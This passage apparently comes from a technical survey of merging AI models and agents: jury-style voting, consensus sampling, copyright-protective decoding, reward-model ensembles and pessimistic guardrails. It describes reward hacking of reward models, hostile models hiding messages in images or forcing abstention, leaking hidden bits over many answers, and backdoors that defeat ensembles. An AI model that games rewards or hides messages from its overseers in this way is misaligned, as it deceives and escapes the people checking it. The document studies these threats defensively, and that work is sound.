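So far, each member has accepted an option exactly when it judged the option good. A member that cares about the group's decision may have a reason to do otherwise. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). A jury that can convict only with every juror's consent is a unanimous coalition.

A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. Their agreement is strong evidence of guilt, and it may outweigh the juror's own doubts. A juror who wants the right verdict may therefore vote to convict someone who seems innocent. But if every juror always did this, the others' votes would carry no information, and jurors would have no reason to ignore their own doubts. In equilibrium, jurors with doubts vote to convict some of the time.

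Suppose half of all options are bad, the two mistakes are equally costly, and three members have the usual 90% accuracy. If one member judges an option to be bad and the other two honestly accept it, the option is good with a probability of 90%. So a member that expects honesty from the others should accept too. Let σ be the probability that a member accepts an option it judges to be bad. Each member then accepts good options with probability 0.9 + 0.1σ and bad ones with probability 0.1 + 0.9σ. A doubtful member is indifferent if the others' acceptances exactly balance its own doubts:

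((0.9 + 0.1σ) / (0.1 + 0.9σ))² = 9

The solution is σ ≈ 0.23. The unanimous coalition accepts 78.7% of good options and 2.9% of bad ones, compared with 72.9% and 0.1% when members are honest. Although it accepts more bad options, its overall error rate falls from 13.6% to 12.1%. As the number of members grows, the share of bad options it accepts approaches 8.4% instead of zero. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that under rules requiring a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity, both kinds of error disappear as the jury grows.

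The members vote strategically here because unanimity is too strict for their own aims. If wrongly accepting an option is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and good and bad options are equally common, t is 1 and majority rule would be best. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that honest voting makes sense for members with common aims only if the rule is the best way to combine honest votes. If the three members cared enough about avoiding bad options to put t between 9 and 729, none of them would gain by accepting an option it judged bad. Strategic voting is therefore a problem mainly when the designer fears bad options more than the members do.

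Unilateral choice instead makes strategic members stricter, because a member's acceptance matters only if nobody else accepts, which is evidence against the option. In the same example, the unilateral coalition's bad acceptances fall from 27.1% to 21.3%. Taking the others' inaction into account therefore partly corrects for the unilateralist's curse.

Peter Coughlan argued in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two features of real juries. One is the mistrial. Where acquittal also requires unanimity, a disagreement leads to a new trial, so a juror with doubts doesn't have to choose between conviction and acquittal. A merged agent can similarly ask a human whenever its members disagree. If one member has doubts and the other two accept the option, accepting it too carries a 10% risk of error. The member does better to object if asking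 the human is less than a tenth as bad as an error, assuming the human gets the answer right.

Coughlan also points out that jurors talk before they vote. If they all weigh the two mistakes in roughly the same way, they can reveal their judgements honestly in a preliminary poll and then vote together for whatever the combined evidence supports. This leads to better decisions by their own standard, but it can remove the strictness that a designer wanted from unanimity. If the three members considered the two mistakes equally bad, they would all accept any option that at least two of them had judged to be good, and so would accept 2.8% of bad options, the same as under majority rule.

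Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested these predictions in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people voted on which of two jars they had been given. Each person saw one ball drawn from the jar, and its colour pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. One answer stood for conviction, and in some rounds it needed a unanimous vote. In those rounds, people whose ball pointed the other way voted for this answer about 36% of the time in groups of three, compared with the 31% the theory predicts, and about 48% in groups of six, compared with a predicted 65%.

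People did vote strategically, but the groups did better than the theory implied. They made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. One reason is that people in the larger groups were less willing to ignore their own evidence than it predicted. When the groups held a preliminary poll, most people reported their evidence honestly.

The optimisers in Nardo's definition can't vote strategically in response to one another, because their choice sets depend only on the task. Artificial members might vote strategically if they know the merging rule and can reason about the other members, as a language model could if its prompt described the panel. They might also learn to do this without such reasoning if the designer trains them on the results of the merged agent's choices. Under unanimity, a member's decision affects those results only when every other member accepts,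 so training would adjust the member only to those cases.

Members trained in this way may not be safe to use elsewhere. In the example with equal costs, each strategic member accepts 31% of bad options because it relies on the others to reject them. If the designer later switched to majority rule without retraining the members, the merged agent would accept about 23% of bad options. Training could also teach one member to accept everything. If the other two remained honest, the overall error rate would be 10%, lower than the 12.1% in the equilibrium where all three behave alike, but only two of the agent's three apparent vetoes would work. Designers can avoid these problems by training and testing each member on the accuracy of its own judgements, and by collecting those judgements before the members see one another's.

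## Merging generative models through their probabilities

The members in earlier sections each accept some options and reject the rest. A generative model, such as a text or image generator, gives every possible output a probability and draws one at random. Turning these probabilities into a choice set doesn't work well. If a model accepts every output with a probability above zero, it accepts almost everything, because language models usually give even absurd texts some tiny probability. If it accepts only the output it happens to draw, two models will almost never agree on anything long. For example, if two models have a one in four chance of picking the same word at each step, the probability that they write the same 100-word text is less than 10⁻⁶⁰.

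Merging the probabilities themselves is more useful. The pointwise minimum gives each output the lowest probability that any member gives it. This corresponds to the intersection, because one member can make an output rare by giving it a low probability. The mixture gives each output the average of the members' probabilities, so sampling from it is the same as picking a member at random and sampling from that member. This corresponds to the union, because one member can make an output common.

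The minimums add up to less than 1 unless the models are identical, so we divide them by their total, Z, to get a probability distribution. Z measures the models' overlap, from 0 if they have no possible output in common to 1 if they are identical.

### Keeping copied works out

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used the minimum to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They split the data in two so that each work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and draw from

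p(y) = min{q₁(y), q₂(y)} / Z

where q₁(y) and q₂(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the output y. Nothing is more than 1/Z times as likely under p as under either model. One of the two models has never seen any given work and could reproduce it only by chance, so the merged model is very unlikely to reproduce it either, provided that Z isn't tiny.

Suppose two models have each memorised a different work. Each model outputs its memorised work half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both models share. The minimum gives both works a probability of zero and leaves only the shared distribution, with Z equal to one half. The mixture still outputs one of the two works half the time.

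The guarantee is relative to a model trained without access to the work. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for a copy, a model that was never trained on the poem would also copy it, so the guarantee allows this. The guarantee also depends on how the designer splits the data. If a work may appear in up to m items, the designer needs m + 1 parts and m + 1 models, so that at least one model has not been trained on the work.

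To draw from the minimum, one can draw y from q₁, keep it with probability min{1, q₂(y)/q₁(y)}, and otherwise try again, which takes 1/Z attempts on average. Vyas and colleagues tested a related filter on a model trained on small photographs, with two of the images repeated until they made up about 2% of the data. The filter discarded an image if the model was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to produce it as either of two models trained on half the data. It removed 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 they sampled after filtering was a copy. Even a threshold as high as 2⁵⁰⁰ is useful because they estimate that a model not trained on a particular image would produce it by chance with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

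### Merging one word at a time

For language models, Vyas and colleagues also merged probabilities one token at a time, which takes much less computation than working with whole texts. The merged models predicted text slightly better than the originals. But merging step by step has a weakness here too, because rescaling the probabilities at every step hides how far the models have already diverged.

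Suppose the first model has memorised a passage and gives its next word a probability of 99%. The second model was not trained on the passage but gives the word 20% because it is a fairly natural continuation. All other words together get 1% from the first model and 80% from the second, so their minimums add up to at most 1%. After rescaling, the memorised word has a probability of at least 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. If the probabilities are the same for 50 words in a row, the merged model copies all 50 with a probability of at least 8.7%, although the second model would write them with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁵. Another version of the method, which uses the square root of the product of the two probabilities, would still give each memorised word at least 83%.

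*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by taking the whole text so far into account. Its method, CP-Fuse, multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities and adjusts the powers at each step. If one model has given the text so far a higher probability than the other has, CP-Fuse either chooses the next word so that the two models' expected log-probabilities for the extended text are equal, or draws the word from the other model alone. In the example, the first model's probability for the text would soon be so much higher than the second's that CP-Fuse would draw from the second alone, and the memorised word's probability would fall to 20%.

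The test of CP-Fuse used pairs of models trained on separate sets of 3,000 samples for so long that they memorised much of the data. The table shows the average length, in characters, of exact matches in the worst 5% of outputs, averaged over the two sets. The word-by-word method is the square-root version.

| Method | Python code | Mathematical abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the text | 1,432 | 1,484 | 1,229 |
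| Model trained on the other set | 44 | 37 | 24 |
| Word-by-word merging | 279 | 252 | 34 |
| CP-Fuse | 69 | 52 | 27 |

CP-Fuse copied only slightly more text than a model that had never seen it. It also remained useful, solving 47% of the problems in one programming test, while the two original models solved 43% and 42%. But Abad and colleagues give no bound on the probability that CP-Fuse copies a particular work, and they assume that no protected work is in both models' training sets.

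Another method, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), starts from a single model that the designer already considers safe and limits how far each token's distribution may depart from that model's. These per-token limits add up to a limit for the whole text, but they apply to the average departure, so a particular text could still become much more likely than under the safe model.

Accuracy also depends on whether the models are merged over whole texts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes an algorithm that develops several partial texts at once and favours those that look most promising as a whole. Merging rules that favour agreement improved accuracy more reliably than averaging did, and they did better the more closely the algorithm approximated the merged distribution over whole texts.

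Even a bound on whole texts applies to only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' definition and still let users copy works verbatim, because the definition gives no guarantee across many prompts. If each answer may be twice as likely as under the safe model, a particular series of 100 answers may be 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

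### Consensus sampling

The copyright method relies on knowing that at least one model never saw the work. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, adapted it for cases where some of the models may be unsafe or even hostile and nobody knows which. The designer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

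1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these probabilities from lowest to highest.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest divided by the average of all k. Otherwise, discard y.

If no round returns an output, the merged model abstains.

The merged model can produce an output only if at least k − s + 1 of the k models give it a probability above zero, so s determines how much agreement is needed. With s = 1, all the models must do so, and the merged model draws from the pointwise minimum. With s = k, one model is enough, and the merged model is the mixture. Values in between work like a quota rule.

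For any set of unsafe outputs, call a model's probability of producing one of them its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

merged model's risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

This follows from the chance that a single round returns y, which is the probability of drawing y in step 1 (the average over all k models) times the probability in step 3. The product is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give to y, so it can't be higher than the average probability that the s safest models give to y. Summing over all the unsafe outputs shows that the chance of a single round returning one of them is no higher than those s models' average risk. With R rounds, the chance is at most R times as high.

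This argument works for any set of unsafe outputs, so the designer doesn't need to define the set or recognise its members. But the algorithm needs the exact probability that each model gives to an output, which many commercial services don't provide.

Now let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each output. Each round returns an output with probability Z, so the merged model abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ.

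### An example with three models

Suppose there are three possible outputs, of which only z is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are fairly safe, and model 3 nearly always produces z. The designer sets s = 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| z (unsafe) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

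The mixture would return z a third of the time. A round of consensus sampling returns x with probability 25%, y with probability 25% and z with probability 5%, so Z is 0.55. The two safest models have an average risk of 5%, which gives the ceilings in the next table.

| Rounds allowed | Abstains | Returns z | Guaranteed ceiling for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 9% | 8% | 15% |
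| 10 | 0.03% | 9% | 50% |

The bound rises much faster than the actual risk. The chances are the same in every round, so z always makes up one eleventh of the answers, or about 9%, and extra rounds only make the merged model answer more often. The bound with a small R therefore looks good partly because abstentions count as safe. If a user asks again after every abstention, the result is the same as allowing more rounds.

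With s = 1, y is the only possible output, because model 1 gives z a probability of zero and model 3 does the same for x. This makes the merged model perfectly safe in this example, but it abstains 73% of the time after three rounds. A hostile model could make it abstain every time by giving a probability of zero to everything the others might produce.

A minority can't do this if s is more than half of k and at least s models are safe and overlap enough. With three models and s = 2, if the two safe models overlap by Δ, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − Δ/2)ᴿ. In the example Δ is 0.9, so the probability of abstaining after three rounds is at most about 17%, whatever model 3 does.

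Using the median probability would also keep a minority from dominating. The medians in the example are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so this rule would return z 10% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for the median too, but it depends on the overlap between the safe models, and that overlap is hard to measure without knowing which models are safe. They also show that no other rule beats consensus sampling on both abstention and worst-case risk. Any rule that abstains no more often lets some output become more likely, relative to the average of some group of s models.

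### Hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with harms that people can't find by inspecting an output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw hidden in a long program. Results from cryptography show that some of these are practically impossible to detect from the output alone. But a model that hides a message in a picture usually gives that picture a much higher probability than other models do, and consensus sampling can use this difference.

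Consensus sampling also limits how much information the unsafe models can transmit. It gives the same results as a procedure that draws R outputs from the safe models and lets the unsafe ones influence only which of these to return, if any. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, so an answer can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information from the unsafe models. With three rounds (R = 3), the limit is 2 bits.

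The first of two experiments used random strings of 64 bits. One safe source was uniform, another produced ones 52% of the time, and an unsafe source hid a message of between 1 and 16 bits. The experiment included 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5, which kept every 95% interval within about 0.7 percentage points of the measured rate. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, as the bound predicts, because a safe source matches a 1-bit message half the time by chance but a 16-bit message only once in 65,536 strings.

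The second experiment used an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid a made-up number in its images. The table shows the results with s = 2 and 95% intervals.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
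| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, not a test against realistic attacks. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The unsafe source gave a probability of 1 to its own image and 0 to everything else, which made that image as easy as possible to reject. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% from these settings alone, and all four are within the measured intervals. The mixture's 33% also follows from the design, since one source in three was unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm runs correctly on real image probabilities, but gives little idea of how it would perform with independently built models.

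### Enough safe models and enough overlap

The bound is only as good as the s safest models. If those models all share a fault, the merged model can have it too, and models often make the same mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but a single jailbreak often works on many models.

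The bound also applies to each prompt separately. The hidden numbers in the image experiment were 67 bits long, so at 2 bits per answer, an unsafe model could in the worst case reveal one of them over 34 answers. Some harms build up over many interactions or depend on how outputs affect different groups, so no list of unsafe outputs describes them.

The most serious practical problem is that the overlap between models can shrink rapidly as the text gets longer. If two models' distributions overlap by 85% at each word, their overlap over a 100-word text can be as low as 0.85¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 11 million. Consensus sampling would then almost always abstain. This is a worst case, because differences in style don't always accumulate. A model that usually uses one style of punctuation may still continue in another if the text began that way.

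*Defense via Consensus* (2026) compares ways to stop a real language model from picking up unwanted traits when it learns from other models' outputs. One of them is consensus sampling on whole outputs, with four models, s = 1 and up to 20 attempts per request. This method accepted only one or two medical answers, too few for the study to report an interval for how often the accepted answers were bad. With s = 1 any one model can block an answer, so a larger s might have let more through, but with a weaker guarantee.

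Overlap should be much higher when few answers are possible, as with a yes-or-no question or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards the distribution of a small model that is unlikely to conceal anything. For example, large models could give the small one short hints and check its answer. Alternatively, the designer can multiply every acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the ceiling on risk by the same factor.

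### Replacing abstention with a best guess

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the highest total.

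The last step can favour outputs that consensus sampling is meant to suppress. In the example with three models, k − s is 1, so the rule picks whichever shortlisted output has the highest probability under any single model. Model 3 gives z a probability of 0.9, and no model gives x or y more than 0.5, so the rule picks z whenever it is on the shortlist, which happens about 69% of the time after three failed rounds. Overall, the merged model returns z about 15% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary consensus sampling, which abstains 9% of the time.

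The new version's bound adds a term equal to the probability that all R rounds fail, multiplied by the probability that the best guess is then unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible because the probability that all rounds fail shrinks as R grows. But that probability shrinks very slowly when the models barely overlap. In the paper's tests, ordinary consensus sampling abstained on about 76% of requests, and the new version has to guess in these cases.

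The tests used simulated unsafe models, made by altering probabilities taken from real models. On average, safe models produced the final answer for 77% of requests under the new version and 13% under the old one. This comparison counts abstentions as failures. Safe models produced about 52% of the answers the old version did give, so the new version still did better with abstentions excluded. But because the new version answered every request, unsafe models produced the final answer for about 23% of requests, up from 12%. An answer from an unsafe model isn't always harmful, and the tests didn't measure whether the answers themselves were harmful.

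The paper also suggests that if someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the model that gave it the highest probability should no longer be used for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models that this method singled out were unsafe. The method can't help with hidden messages or flaws that nobody finds.

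## Merging scores and hypotheses

Members often do more than accept or reject an option. They may score it, and a designer can then merge the scores. Let vᵢ(x) be scorer i's score for option x, and suppose that each scorer accepts any option it rates at least t. The two coalitions then accept

unanimous coalition: {x : minᵢ vᵢ(x) ≥ t}

unilateral coalition: {x : maxᵢ vᵢ(x) ≥ t}

An option's lowest score is at least t exactly when all its scores are, and its highest score is at least t exactly when at least one of them is. Judging options by their worst score is therefore the same as requiring unanimity among satisficers who share the threshold t.

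### Maximising the lowest score

The designer can also drop the threshold and choose the option with the highest minimum score. The table shows this for the six options in the opening example, with speed and safety as the two scores.

| Option | Speed | Safety | Lowest score | Lowest if speeds double | Lowest if speeds halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
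| c | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| d | 4 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| e | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Intersecting the two scorers' best options leaves nothing here. Maximising the lowest score selects c, and it always selects something from a finite menu. In effect, it lowers a high threshold until at least one option meets it on both scores. Because the rule maximises a single number, it satisfies all the consistency conditions for choosing from menus, as long as the scores don't depend on the menu.

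The drawback is that the scores need a common scale. If a change of unit doubles every speed, the rule selects d, and if it halves them, the rule selects b. Adding 4 points to every speed also makes the rule select d, although adding a constant to one scorer's scores never changes which option has the highest average. A scorer whose scores are always lower than everyone else's decides the outcome alone.

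Maximising the lowest score doesn't give the scorers a firm veto either. From the menu {a, e, s} it selects e, whose safety score is only 3, because the lowest scores of the other two options are lower still. A designer who wants a prohibition still needs a fixed threshold and a fallback for when no option reaches it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers train language models partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. People can't rate every answer, so a reward model learns from a sample of their comparisons and scores the rest. The language model may then learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so that their scores keep rising while their quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

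In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent overoptimization by merging the scores of five reward models. One of their rules used the lowest score. They reasoned that the language model can't exploit an error under this rule unless all five reward models share it. They also tested the average score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

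Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It compared pairs of answers, and five much smaller reward models learned from these comparisons. The five differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

The first tests used best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, selecting by the lowest score or the penalised average did not lead to overoptimisation, but selecting by the plain average did when some comparisons were reversed. All three rules chose better answers than a single reward model did, by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data.

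Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Using the lowest score or the penalised average reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, then used different seeds to train five reward models from each one for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

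The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often gave their highest scores to different answers. When the largest models each scored the same 16 summaries, two with the same pretraining gave the top score to the same summary 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two with different pretraining.

The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored an ensemble's chosen answer above an ordinary answer from the same language model. The ensembles chose from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

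| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with the same pretraining, lowest | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five with different pretraining, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five with different pretraining, lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Different pretraining helped under both rules, and the average did slightly better than the minimum, possibly because the minimum is a noisier estimate. If five scorers make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 and their minimum has one of 0.67. The minimum is more useful when a single scorer occasionally overrates an answer by a lot. With the smallest reward models, the minimum did slightly better than the average on summaries.

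Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt determine only the difference between their scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. This makes the lowest score across several reward models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles still rewarded some bad habits. About 8% of the dialogue answers in the human data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training with an ensemble. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Training with individual members produced the same habits. These tests used the members' average score, but using the lowest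 score instead can't remove a fault that every member rewards.

The two studies' results differ partly because of their data. Coste and colleagues reversed comparisons at random, which wouldn't teach the reward models to favour any particular feature. The human comparisons in the other study slightly favoured summaries that copied from the text, so every reward model could learn the same bias, and training then amplified it.

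### Later work on ensembles

The models in both studies were far smaller than current ones, but more recent work has found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. Four models from different developers, including the one in training, evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes". Training was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

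Averaging logarithms comes close to giving each evaluator a veto. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 68%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 16%. The language model still found wrong solutions that the ensemble rewarded.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement among scorers doesn't reveal every error. If every scorer gives an answer one more point, the scores can't show whether the answer is a point better or all the scorers overrate it by a point. Detecting a shared error takes an outside measure of quality, and a single imperfect measure isn't enough because its own errors look like errors that all the scorers share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers exactly and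 a judge from outside the ensemble.

They also calculate how much harm a search can do. Suppose each scorer's errors have variance σ², and the agent selects the answer with the highest average score out of K. If the errors are normal and average zero for each prompt, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

√(2σ² ln K / m), where m is the scorers' number of effective votes, as defined earlier for panels of judges

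The table gives this bound for σ = 1.

| Scorers | Correlation | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

With correlated errors, adding scorers without limit barely lowers the bound, and searching more answers raises it. The bound also applies if the agent maximises the lowest score, because the lowest score is never above the average. But the agent may still choose a worse answer this way, because the bound limits how far a score overstates quality, not how good the answer is.

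*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the case for averaging. It proves that training on a substitute reward also improves the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's outputs, and derives how quickly averaging brings the two rewards closer. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between members.

Separate pretraining gives more varied errors but takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several small output layers and uses the lowest of their scores. According to a survey of earlier methods in *UMM-RM* (2025), adding separate small sets of trainable parameters worked better than separate output layers alone. The survey also describes averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model.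 This produces a single score, so a low score from one member can no longer rule out an answer.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Using the lowest score protects an agent if at least one scorer is right when the others are too optimistic. An agent that is uncertain about the world can try to meet this condition by keeping every hypothesis that its evidence hasn't made implausible and using each one as a scorer.

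The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step it adds hypotheses to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever hypothesis in the set is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

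Such an agent would avoid exploring, so it can ask a mentor to act for it. It samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's behaviour, and estimates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

The safety guarantee covers any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Consider a "doom" hypothesis that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts no reward ever again. Until E happens, both fit the evidence equally well, so no observation can make doom less probable relative to the truth. If the agent keeps the doom hypothesis, any plan that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different plan or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter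 prove that

probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/w

where w is the initial probability of the doom hypothesis. If w is one in a million, a risk of at most 1% requires β to be 0.99999999. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. However, the agent's list must include both the true world and the doom hypothesis, and the guarantee doesn't cover accidents that the mentor causes.

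Harmless events, such as using a new tool for the first time, also have a doom hypothesis, so a very pessimistic agent will leave those to the mentor too. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no limit on the number of requests. The calculation is also intractable unless the hypotheses are very simple.

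The agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

### Imitating only what every leading model supports

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that tries to copy a person, called the demonstrator. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator behaves. The agent ranks these models from most to least probable and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. With α = 0.05 and probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, the agent keeps the first three.

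For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. For example, if one kept model puts the demonstrator's probability of turning left at 70% and right at 30%, and another puts both at 50%, the agent turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. Consensus sampling also uses the lowest probabilities, but it abstains instead of asking a demonstrator.

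If the true model is among those kept, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Requests can raise the total probability slightly above the demonstrator's. If the first model in the example is true, the demonstrator turns right in 30% of requests, so the total probability of turning right is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 36%, or 1.2 times the demonstrator's. Over 20 such steps, a sequence of actions could become 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. Long-term safety therefore depends on requests becoming rare.

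Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model has initial probability w, the agent keeps that model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the agent in control, provided that the world reacts the same way to both. But the bound on the event's probability with the agent in control falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, and it gets weaker over time.

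An example of the method involves a travel agency whose demonstrator recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching the client's tastes. The agent started with about half a million models of the demonstrator and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. In most steps, no client needed a recommendation.

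The proven limit on requests is far weaker than this result. It says that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have an expected sum of at most

Nα⁻³(24/w + 12)

where N is the number of possible actions. If all the models in the restaurant example were equally probable at the start, the limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. A smaller α makes the agent less likely to discard the true model, but raises this limit.

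Both the safety guarantee and the limit on requests assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic for a human. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it. The agent's requests become rarer but may never stop, so the demonstrator must remain available to answer them.

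### Blocking actions that might cause harm

Hypotheses can also be used to judge actions that a separate agent proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is true. If the committee averaged its estimates of harm, the other members could outvote the one with the true theory. The highest estimate can't be lower than that member's, so it is a safe upper limit.

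Suppose an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one theory, which has a probability of 10%, and is harmless under the others. The average risk is 9%, so a guardrail that limits the average to 10% would allow the action. A guardrail that applies the same limit to the highest estimate would block it. This second guardrail is a unanimous coalition of satisficers, since an action passes only if its risk is within the limit under every kept theory.

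Bengio and colleagues select theories with the same α rule as the imitator. If the true theory has an initial probability of w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate never falls below the true risk for any action. This holds even if the agent's own behaviour changes the data it sees. For independent data from a fixed source, they show that the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm is eventually enough. But the proof doesn't establish how much data the guardrail needs first.

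These guardrails were tested on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level counts as an explosion and ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. At the start, 1,024 theories were equally likely, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005.

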